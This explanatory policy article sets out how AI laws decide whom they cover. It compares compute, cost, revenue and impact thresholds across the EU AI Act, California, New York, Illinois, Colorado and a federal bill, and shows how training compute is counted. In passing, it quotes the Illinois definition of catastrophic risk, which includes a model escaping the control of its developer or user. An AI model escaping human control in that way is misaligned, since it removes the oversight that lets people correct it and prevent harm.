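# Which AI Developers and Deployers the Law Covers: Triggers Based on Compute, Revenue, Firm Size and Reach

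## What a trigger does and which laws are compared

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by statute, and most of these statutes bind only some of the organisations that build or use it. A *developer* builds an AI system, which for most current systems involves training a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, using text, images or other data, until the model's output is useful. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own business, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants with software it bought. A few developers spend billions of dollars a year on the most capable general-purpose models. Far more are start-ups, university groups or ordinary companies that adapt someone else's model for a narrow task.

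An annual outside audit might be a minor expense for firms with large budgets and ruinous for a start-up, so a legislature that wants audits has to specify who must get one. A law's *trigger* is the condition that determines whether a duty applies to a firm, a model or a use.

Some triggers describe what a law covers. Colorado's newest AI law, for example, applies to technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as people's jobs and schooling. Laws about the most powerful models usually rely on a *threshold*, a trigger that compares a measured quantity with a fixed number. The quantity is often *training compute*, the total number of operations used to create a model, excluding those used to run it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single arithmetic step. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26,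 which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

A threshold often lets a company work out in advance whether a law will cover it, and it spares the legislature from debating each model separately. Compute is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what concerns the legislature, in this case danger. Any proxy will sometimes give the wrong answer. A law is *over-inclusive* where it covers cases that do not need the duty and *under-inclusive* where it misses cases that do.

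Of twenty hypothetical developers, five have built models that could help someone cause a disaster, and a law sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

| | Could contribute to a disaster | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations | 4 developers, rightly covered | 3 developers, over-inclusion |
| At or below 10^26 operations | 1 developer, under-inclusion | 12 developers, rightly left out |

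The legislature could catch the fifth dangerous developer by lowering the line to 10^25. But if seven of the twelve harmless developers sit between the old line and the new one, the law would cover every dangerous developer and ten harmless ones instead of three. Raising the line has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, the legislature needs a proxy that tracks danger more closely than compute does. How much over-inclusion is tolerable depends on the duty. Ten needless web pages cost little and ten needless audits cost much more, but missing one dangerous developer might be worse than all of them.

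### What a threshold can measure

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked three academic and policy leaders how the state should govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and subjects those above it to more scrutiny than those below. According to the report, older thresholds serve two purposes. Some spare small firms a burden. For example, the US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts certain businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping records. Others focus a regulator's attention, which is why US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer federal supervision.

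The California authors sort the available quantities into four kinds.

- *Properties of the developer*, such as its number of employees or its revenue. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from logging injuries.
- *Properties of the cost* of making a model, including money and training compute. Their parallel is a US clean-air programme that requires permits from facilities emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant.
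- *Properties of the model itself*, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. A limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product, works in the same way.
- *Impact*, such as the number of commercial users. The European Union's Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

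Triggers can also be divided into two broader types that overlap with these four. A *model-based trigger* depends on a property of a model, including the compute or money used to train it, and an *entity-based trigger* depends on a property of the company.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule by default. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt firms by head count or revenue. If it fears misuse of a particular capability, it should base the threshold on test results for that capability, and if it fears large-scale disruption from wide adoption, on impact. But the best-matched quantity may be hard to use, for three practical reasons.

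The first is timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the computers. It learns how the model scores on tests of dangerous capabilities only once the model exists, and how many people depend on the model only after release. A law therefore cannot sensibly base rules for handling training data on a user count that arrives a year later. The second is measurement, since a threshold is unworkable if nobody agrees how to measure it. The third is whether outsiders can check the result. Another laboratory may be able to repeat a test of a model's capabilities, but checking a compute figure may require access to records of the developer's computers, and outsiders may have no way to see the size of a training data set. The authors cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that widespread inaction may follow when the regulated firm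 alone decides whether the law covers it.

The quantities that a company knows early therefore tend to be weaker proxies for harm, while those more closely tied to harm are known late or are hard to measure. The recommendations in the California study reflect this. It advises against using compute alone and says that, if compute is used at all, it should be an easy first filter to identify developers for closer scrutiny. It calls tests of risk and measures of impact promising, but acknowledges that there is no agreement on which tests to trust and that developers of openly downloadable models may not know who uses them. The March 2025 draft of the study drew more than 60 submissions. Those that discussed compute thresholds all agreed that the flaws were significant, but some defended the thresholds as necessary and others wanted the study to reject them more firmly.

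The study is most critical of ordinary measures of company size. Such measures can miss small organisations that build influential and potentially risky models, and the study cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A size test can also cover a large, established firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A law can avoid this second problem by applying a revenue test only to companies that have passed a compute threshold, which excludes a supermarket chain with enormous revenue and no large model. But a small developer of a dangerous model still escapes any duties that depend on revenue. California combined compute and revenue tests in this way in SB 53, enacted a few months after the study appeared.

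### Tiers, presumptions and designations

Lawmakers can use *tiers* to make a law less blunt than a single threshold would. Each tier is a level of duty with its own trigger, so a company that crosses a second threshold has more duties than one that crosses only the first. The state laws on powerful models have two tiers. A *frontier developer* is one that has trained, or begun to train, a *frontier model*, meaning a general-purpose foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

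A *presumption* is a provisional conclusion that the law draws from a number. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model with the most advanced capabilities counts as a *systemic-risk model*, and the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company may argue that its model is an exception, whereas under a plain threshold the compute figure alone would settle the classification.

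Under *designation*, a regulator decides that a named model or firm is covered, whether or not it meets the numerical threshold. An annex to the EU act lists factors the regulator may weigh, including the size of the data set, the energy used in training, results on capability tests and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Bommasani and colleagues also describe how a scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that the fixed thresholds have missed. Designation can correct under-inclusion one case at a time, but a company below the threshold can no longer be sure that the law doesn't cover it.

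### Catastrophe and unfairness

Legislatures have regulated AI with two different aims, one of which is to prevent catastrophe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

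The other aim is to prevent unfair decisions about individuals. A *consequential decision* is one about a person's access to things like a job, loan, home, insurance or health care. Most state AI laws and proposals have this aim or deal with consumer deception. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* treats New York's focus on catastrophe as the exception.

Laws meant to prevent catastrophes focus on the developer, who can test the model before anyone else has it, protect its weights from theft and hold back a release. Any user could cause the harm, including one who stole the model, so a list of approved users would help little. Unfairness depends much more on how the model is used. A company that drafts newsletters with a language model raises no concern until it also uses the model to rank job applicants, and often only the deployer knows which use is happening.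 The deployer also has the applicant's file and can explain a decision or have a person review it.

A trigger that works for one kind of law can fail in another. A hiring law that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss a simple scoring program that rejected thousands of applicants, because such a program needs almost no compute. A catastrophe law that exempted every firm with fewer than 50 employees would leave out a small laboratory with a dangerous model, because the number of employees can affect whether a firm can afford the paperwork but doesn't determine what its model can do.

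Some laws cross this division. Colorado's fairness laws put duties on developers as well as deployers, since an employer cannot explain a tool that its supplier never documented. The EU act covers both aims in separate chapters, one on high-risk uses and another on general-purpose models. The division is fairly sharp in US federal drafting, however. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risk, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users according to how they use AI.

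### The laws and bills, as of December 2026

Several of these texts have changed since their first publication, and older commentary often describes a version that is no longer law.

SB 1047 never became law. California's SB 53, its narrower successor, has been in force since January 2026.

Under the original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a model had to pass both a compute test of 10^26 operations and a cost test of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's governor often signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then amend it, as happened here. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version and replaces it with a new article. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York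 Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

Illinois came third, with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, and the enacted text matches that description. The act defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. Such a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. A frontier developer is large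 if its revenue was "in excess of $500,000,000 in the preceding calendar year", under an *affiliate rule* that adds together companies under common control. All frontier developers must publish a short report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large ones must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit, both from 2028. The fines in the act's general penalty clause also apply only to large frontier developers.

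Colorado has replaced its AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed the original, SB 24-205, widely known as the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, its start date was later moved from February to 30 June 2026. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. On 14 May, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces the earlier act. The old law dealt with "high-risk" AI systems. The new one covers automated decision-making technology used to "materially influence a consequential decision" (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*). The law firm Ogletree Deakins counts seven domains in which a decision can qualify, including education and employment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by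 Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it.

There is no federal statute, only a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It starts from the same 10^26 operations as the states and adds two higher tiers. Each of these combines revenue with spending on AI development, over the preceding 36 months and with affiliates included. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe efforts to pass binding safeguards as stalled in Congress that month, after Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other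 AI safety bills. The White House accord that AI executives signed on 29 September is voluntary and covers the companies that joined by signing, so it needs no threshold.

| Text | What is measured | Number | Who is covered | Main duty | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Training compute and training cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Developers of such models | Safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | Vetoed September 2024 |
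| EU AI Act, rules on systemic-risk models | Training compute, as a presumption; designation also possible | Over 10^25 FLOP | Developers of general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Use in consequential decisions; deployer's employees | Under 50 employees: exempt from some duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Signed May 2024; repealed and replaced by SB 26-189 |
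| Colorado SB 26-189 | Material influence on a consequential decision | None in the definition of covered technology | Developers and deployers | Documentation, notices and rights for the people affected | Enacted 14 May 2026; effective 1 January 2027 unless litigation delays it |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million a year | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Published safety framework (large only); incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
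| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training compute, then revenue | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million a year | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Published safety framework (large only); incident reports | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute, then revenue | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million a year | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Published safety framework and annual outside audit (large only); incident reports | Enacted July 2026; registration of large developers from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
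| Federal FRONTIER Act | Training compute, then revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Over 10^26 operations; over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending; over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending | Frontier, large and very large frontier developers | Incident reports (all); safety framework and audit (large); continuing assessment by a licensed outside body (very large) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026; not law |

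## Training compute: how it is counted and what it predicts

A language model consists mostly of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the computer runs the model forward to produce a prediction and then works backward to find how each parameter should change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, put the forward pass at about two operations per parameter and the backward pass at about four. The usual estimate is therefore:

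training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

That is less than a hundredth of 10^25. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would pass 10^26:

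6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, falls in between at about 3.8 × 10^25. A more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula is off by about 6%. For *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula must count only those active parameters.

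A developer can also work from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their *utilisation*, the share of that peak they reached. Utilisation in training is usually between 20% and 60%, because parts of a chip have to wait for data or for earlier steps to finish. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer runs 40,000 of them for 87 days (about 7.5 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total matches that of the hypothetical model above:

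40,000 × (7.5 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The two methods rarely agree this closely. Erben and colleagues tried both on 23 models with enough published detail, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, prefers to count operations, because the hardware method requires outsiders to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, since a developer has its own utilisation records and can share them without revealing the model's design. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size matter mainly to developers whose models are close to a threshold, because the thresholds in use are ten times apart.

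### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute when the EU act and a US executive order, since revoked, had recently adopted thresholds for it. Their argument depends mainly on four claims:

- More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm.
- A developer can work out the figure before training begins.
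- The figure is cheap to measure, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design.
- Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold leaves small firms alone.

They concluded that compute should serve as an *initial filter* that picks out models for notification, testing and risk assessment. Test results would then determine which safeguards the developer needed, apart from a few precautions during training. More generally, they proposed that lawmakers attach light, provisional duties to crude proxies and reserve heavier duties for measures that are closer to the risk. Toner and Fist had reached a similar view after workshops with academics, companies and civil society groups. They thought compute could help to define the most advanced models but would probably not be enough on its own.

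### Timing, checking and cost

The practical claims have held up fairly well. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer knows a model's approximate size and maximum possible compute 3 to 12 months before training starts, then settles the design and commits the chips in the last two weeks. A law can therefore require notice before the developer has spent most of the money. This assumes that training has a start date, but a developer that updates one model continuously never commits to a single run.

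Checking estimates of compute is harder. A regulator can ask for both kinds and investigate if they are far apart, but a dishonest developer could falsify both. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, know how many a customer used and for how long, and they could report this without seeing the model. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues also think it is unclear whether the EU act lets regulators demand such records. Outsiders could therefore check compute more easily than most other quantities, but they may not do so.

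The claim about small firms was true in 2024 but becomes less true each year, because smaller companies can afford to reach a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. They also reported that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling every 2.1 years. If that pace has held, the $7 million run cost about $3 million by the end of 2026.

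### How well compute has tracked capability

Everything else depends on the claim about capability, which combines three claims: more compute makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction makes it more capable, and greater capability brings more risk. Researchers have measured the first relationship many times and call the patterns they found *scaling laws*. The second is less consistent, since some abilities improve in jumps and a few get worse as models grow. The third depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accepted all of this and called compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

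The largest recent data set covers only the links from compute to capability. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, controlling for release date and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a model that got half the questions right would be expected to get about 69% right.

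Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. The rest came from methods shared across the field, methods particular to one developer, and features of individual models. At the frontier, the paper's estimate is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. That figure gives some support to a threshold aimed at the few most advanced models, but the 32% figure is more relevant to a law meant to catch every model with a given ability. The frontier estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from breaking down the scores of just two models, the best at the start of the period (a version of Meta's Llama) and the best at the end (OpenAI's GPT-4.5).

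Below the frontier, better methods have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. Among major developers, the compute used by the smallest model to reach a modest score of 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell fifty-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Methods shared across the field made compute about 7.5 times more effective between early 2023 and late 2024, so a threshold fixed at 10^25 operations corresponds to a more capable model each year.

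Individual models also vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than models at the 10th. This variation complicates one of the checks that Erben and colleagues suggest, which is to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The developer of such a model might have under-reported its compute, but it might equally have trained the model efficiently.

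Compute data are also scarcest for the best models, where regulators most need them. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found the relationship in its title, but left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because no compute estimates existed for them.

### Reasoning models and computation at the time of use

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, as its main example against compute thresholds. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before replying. It used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In mathematics and coding, o1 did much better than earlier frontier models, and o1-mini, a far smaller version released alongside it, also beat many of them. It is not publicly known whether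 training o1 took more than 10^26 operations, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think training o1-mini almost certainly did not.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability for two reasons. First, a full count includes reinforcement learning, which is part of training, but reinforcement learning added far more capability per operation than further *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Second, a training threshold does not count *inference compute*, the operations used to run a finished model, even though o1 gives better answers when it uses more of it.

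*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by staff at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, illustrates the size of the effect by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-4o, the earlier model, scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while o1 at its high-effort setting scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. The paper's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. OpenAI has not confirmed either point, and the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of o1 thinking for longer.

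According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth. GPT-4.5 is also the model at the top of the data that Mertens and colleagues used, and GPT-5 overtook it on many tasks within months of the end of the period they studied.

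Epoch AI did not expect this to last. Developers had at first spent little on the new methods, and once that spending caught up, further gains would again require larger compute totals. Meanwhile, progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that on three of four measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times faster than that of other models. The fourth showed no acceleration.

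Reinforcement learning has grown so much that one argument in Heim and Koessler's 2024 defence no longer holds. They wanted laws to count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added only around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages made up 10–20% of a frontier model's training compute, and Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. In a 2025 study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all compute that directly updates the final model's parameters. They remarked that they would probably not have foreseen the shift a year earlier.

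The six-operations formula can also undercount the compute used in reinforcement learning, because a model may use far more compute producing attempts than learning from them. In an extreme case, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from that move. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the operations.

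### Tools and systems of many models

Developers can also make a model more capable after training without adding to its training compute. One way is *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other programs.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) argues that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. Ansari also points to scaffolding and to compression that fits capable models onto consumer hardware. This argument is hard to reconcile with the 80–90% figure from Mertens and colleagues, but the disagreement is partly due to differences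 in dates and methods. Ansari reviews other people's research and does not measure the relationship, while the data that Mertens and colleagues used stop in March 2025 and cover a single main test. A reasonable reading is that developers still need a great deal of compute to reach the frontier, but that the compute total is no longer a reliable guide to which model there is best.

A similar question is whether to add up the compute of several small models that work together, when each is well below a threshold. Erben and colleagues would not. They argue that sending each question to the most suitable model, or choosing the best of several answers, typically adds no ability beyond those the individual models already have. This seems right for systems that pick among answers, but less convincing when models divide up a long task, check each other's work and use tools, because together they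 might finish a job that no single model could. The study does not test that case.

### Distillation and the disputed items

*Distillation* means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can learn from text the teacher generates or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student needs much less compute than it would to reach the same level without a teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta used distillation for the smaller models in its Llama 4 family.

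The training compute attributed to a student model depends on which operations are counted. Suppose the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model from the start of this section is the teacher for a student with 30 billion parameters. The student trains on 10 trillion tokens of the teacher's output, none of it public. The teacher generates each token in one forward pass, which takes about 2 × 10^12 operations.

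| What the count includes | Running total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's work in producing the text | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Also the teacher's own training | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The same student model is below both the EU and US state thresholds on the narrowest count, between them on the middle count, and above both on the widest. Following the European Commission's guidelines gives the middle count.

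Distillation is one of several items on which people disagree. The Commission has published answers for most of them.

| Item | Why people disagree | European Commission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (text or other data that a model produced) | Developers can reuse it for many models | Include the work of producing it, unless the data are public |
| Failed experiments | Staff learn from them, but the final model contains nothing of them | May leave out if the developer discards the results |
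| Reward models (which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning) | They shape the result but are separate models | May leave out their training |
| A teacher's training | The student benefits from it, but the teacher is a separate model | May leave out |
| Continual learning after release | Training and use become the same activity | No specific rule; the act refers to work "prior to deployment" |

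Generating synthetic data can add a lot to the compute count. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that could also be used for other models, just as nobody counts the effort behind human writing. But they acknowledge that the recitals of the EU act list synthetic data generation among the things to count.

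Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what happens when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier saved copy. The Commission's list has no entry for this. A hardware estimate includes the repeated training because the chips did the work, but the formula leaves it out if the developer enters only the planned number of tokens.

Continual learning could broaden the definition of training compute the most. If a model learns from every conversation, a law might have to count all the computation used to run it. Heavy use alone could then push a model over a threshold. The hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model would add another 10^26 operations for every 50 trillion tokens it processed.

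Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider AI systems that do AI research. A covered model might discover a much more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. It is unclear whether any of the first model's compute should count towards the new model's total. The Commission lets developers leave out compute that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. It doesn't say whether they can also leave out compute when an AI system learns the lessons.

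### Hooker's objection and the first filter

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, Hooker argued that compute is an increasingly unpredictable guide to capability, that small models often outperform larger ones, and that the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 have no clear scientific basis. Hooker also objected that thresholds ignore data quality and training technique, that policies are vague about how to count compute, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date.

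Erben and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that lawmakers should explain their numbers, and they do not think a threshold can track a fixed level of capability over time. They would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review it twice a year. They rely on the EU act's power of designation to cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler had earlier replied that Hooker paid too little attention to the purpose of a threshold, which is to serve as a first filter and so does not require an accurate measure of risk.

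Other writers, including critics of compute thresholds, have since moved towards the same position. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, from an industry body, treats compute as a stopgap until direct tests of capability mature. Ansari is much more critical but still finds thresholds useful as a "pre-screen", and Epoch AI thinks they can help regulators choose which models to examine. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes continuing disagreement, with some scholars wanting to avoid compute thresholds altogether and others accepting them only in combination with more direct measures of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead of on compute.

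The filter argument works well against the charge of over-inclusion if the law attaches only light duties to the threshold. The developer of a harmless model that crosses it then has to notify a regulator and run some tests, and the matter can end there. The argument is weaker against the charge of under-inclusion, because models that the filter misses get no further review. The EU can use its power of designation to cover such models, but the definition of a frontier model in the California, New York and Illinois laws includes no equivalent. Even in the EU, the threshold may matter more than intended. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the 10^25 presumption to work as a cut-off in practice, because the regulator has too few staff to examine every general-purpose model. The regulator can watch a handful of well-known companies, but Caputo expects many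 more companies to produce frontier models as capability comes to depend less on enormous training runs.

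## Compute and cost thresholds in SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

A compute threshold alone will impose duties on some companies that don't need them. To limit this, SB 1047 added a cost condition, so a model counted only if its training was expensive as well as large. The EU AI Act has no cost condition, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

### SB 1047: more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million

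The final text of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), put duties on the developer of a *covered model*. A newly trained model had to meet both of these conditions:

- Its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- That amount of computing cost more than $100 million.

Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the compute threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. The cost threshold was meant to exclude smaller companies. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's sponsors wrote that most AI start-ups, and all companies that only build applications, would have few or no new duties. A compute threshold alone would not have excluded smaller companies for long, because a fixed number of operations gets cheaper every year.

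The developer had to reasonably assess the cost of the computing at the average market price for cloud computing when training began, regardless of what it had actually paid. A company with its own data centre or free cloud credits would have used the same price as one renting chips at the full rate. Salaries and data purchases did not count. Because the price was set at the start of training, a covered model would have stayed covered if prices later fell.

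The hypothetical training run in the previous section used 40,000 H100 chips for 87 days, or about 84 million chip-hours. SB 1047 would have covered the model if the market price of a chip-hour were above about $1.20. The run costs $167 million at $2 per chip-hour and $84 million at $1.

Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, $70 million for 10^26 operations and a doubling every 2.1 years in what a dollar buys, give a rough idea of how the two conditions would have drifted apart. If that pace holds:

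| | Mid-2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10^26 operations | $70 million | $31 million | $16 million | $8 million |
| Operations that $100 million buys | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

These are not the cloud prices the bill called for, which also depend on demand for the chips, so the dates could be off by years. The direction is clearer. Over time, a fixed compute threshold reaches smaller companies, while a fixed cost threshold covers only larger and larger runs. SB 1047 covered a model only if it met both conditions, and on these figures the cost condition was the stricter one from the beginning. By the end of 2026, a developer could have used three times 10^26 operations without being covered. Better training methods would have widened the gap further.

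The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. But according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the agency could change only the compute figures, not the dollar figures. The dollar figures would have risen each year with California's consumer prices, even while computing got cheaper.

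The agency could therefore have narrowed the law's coverage but probably not widened it. If 10^26 operations cost $31 million, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have covered any more developers, because models between the two figures would still have cost too little to meet the cost condition. Raising the threshold far enough would have exempted some developers.

The largest developers now spend so much that $100 million is a small sum to them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that later rate, $100 million is about a day's spending, though the spending also covers much besides training. The cost condition would still have separated start-ups from the largest developers, but it would have become less and less useful for distinguishing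 among a large developer's own models.

### The EU scheme

Under the EU AI Act, a *provider* is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A provider first has to work out whether its model is general-purpose, and then whether it is a systemic-risk model.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. The Commission based the figure on a recital, an explanatory passage in the act, that mentions models with at least a billion parameters. It looked at eight models of very roughly that size and estimated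 that their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had consulted on a different figure, but changed it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and neither is one that only plays chess or predicts the weather. Even a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

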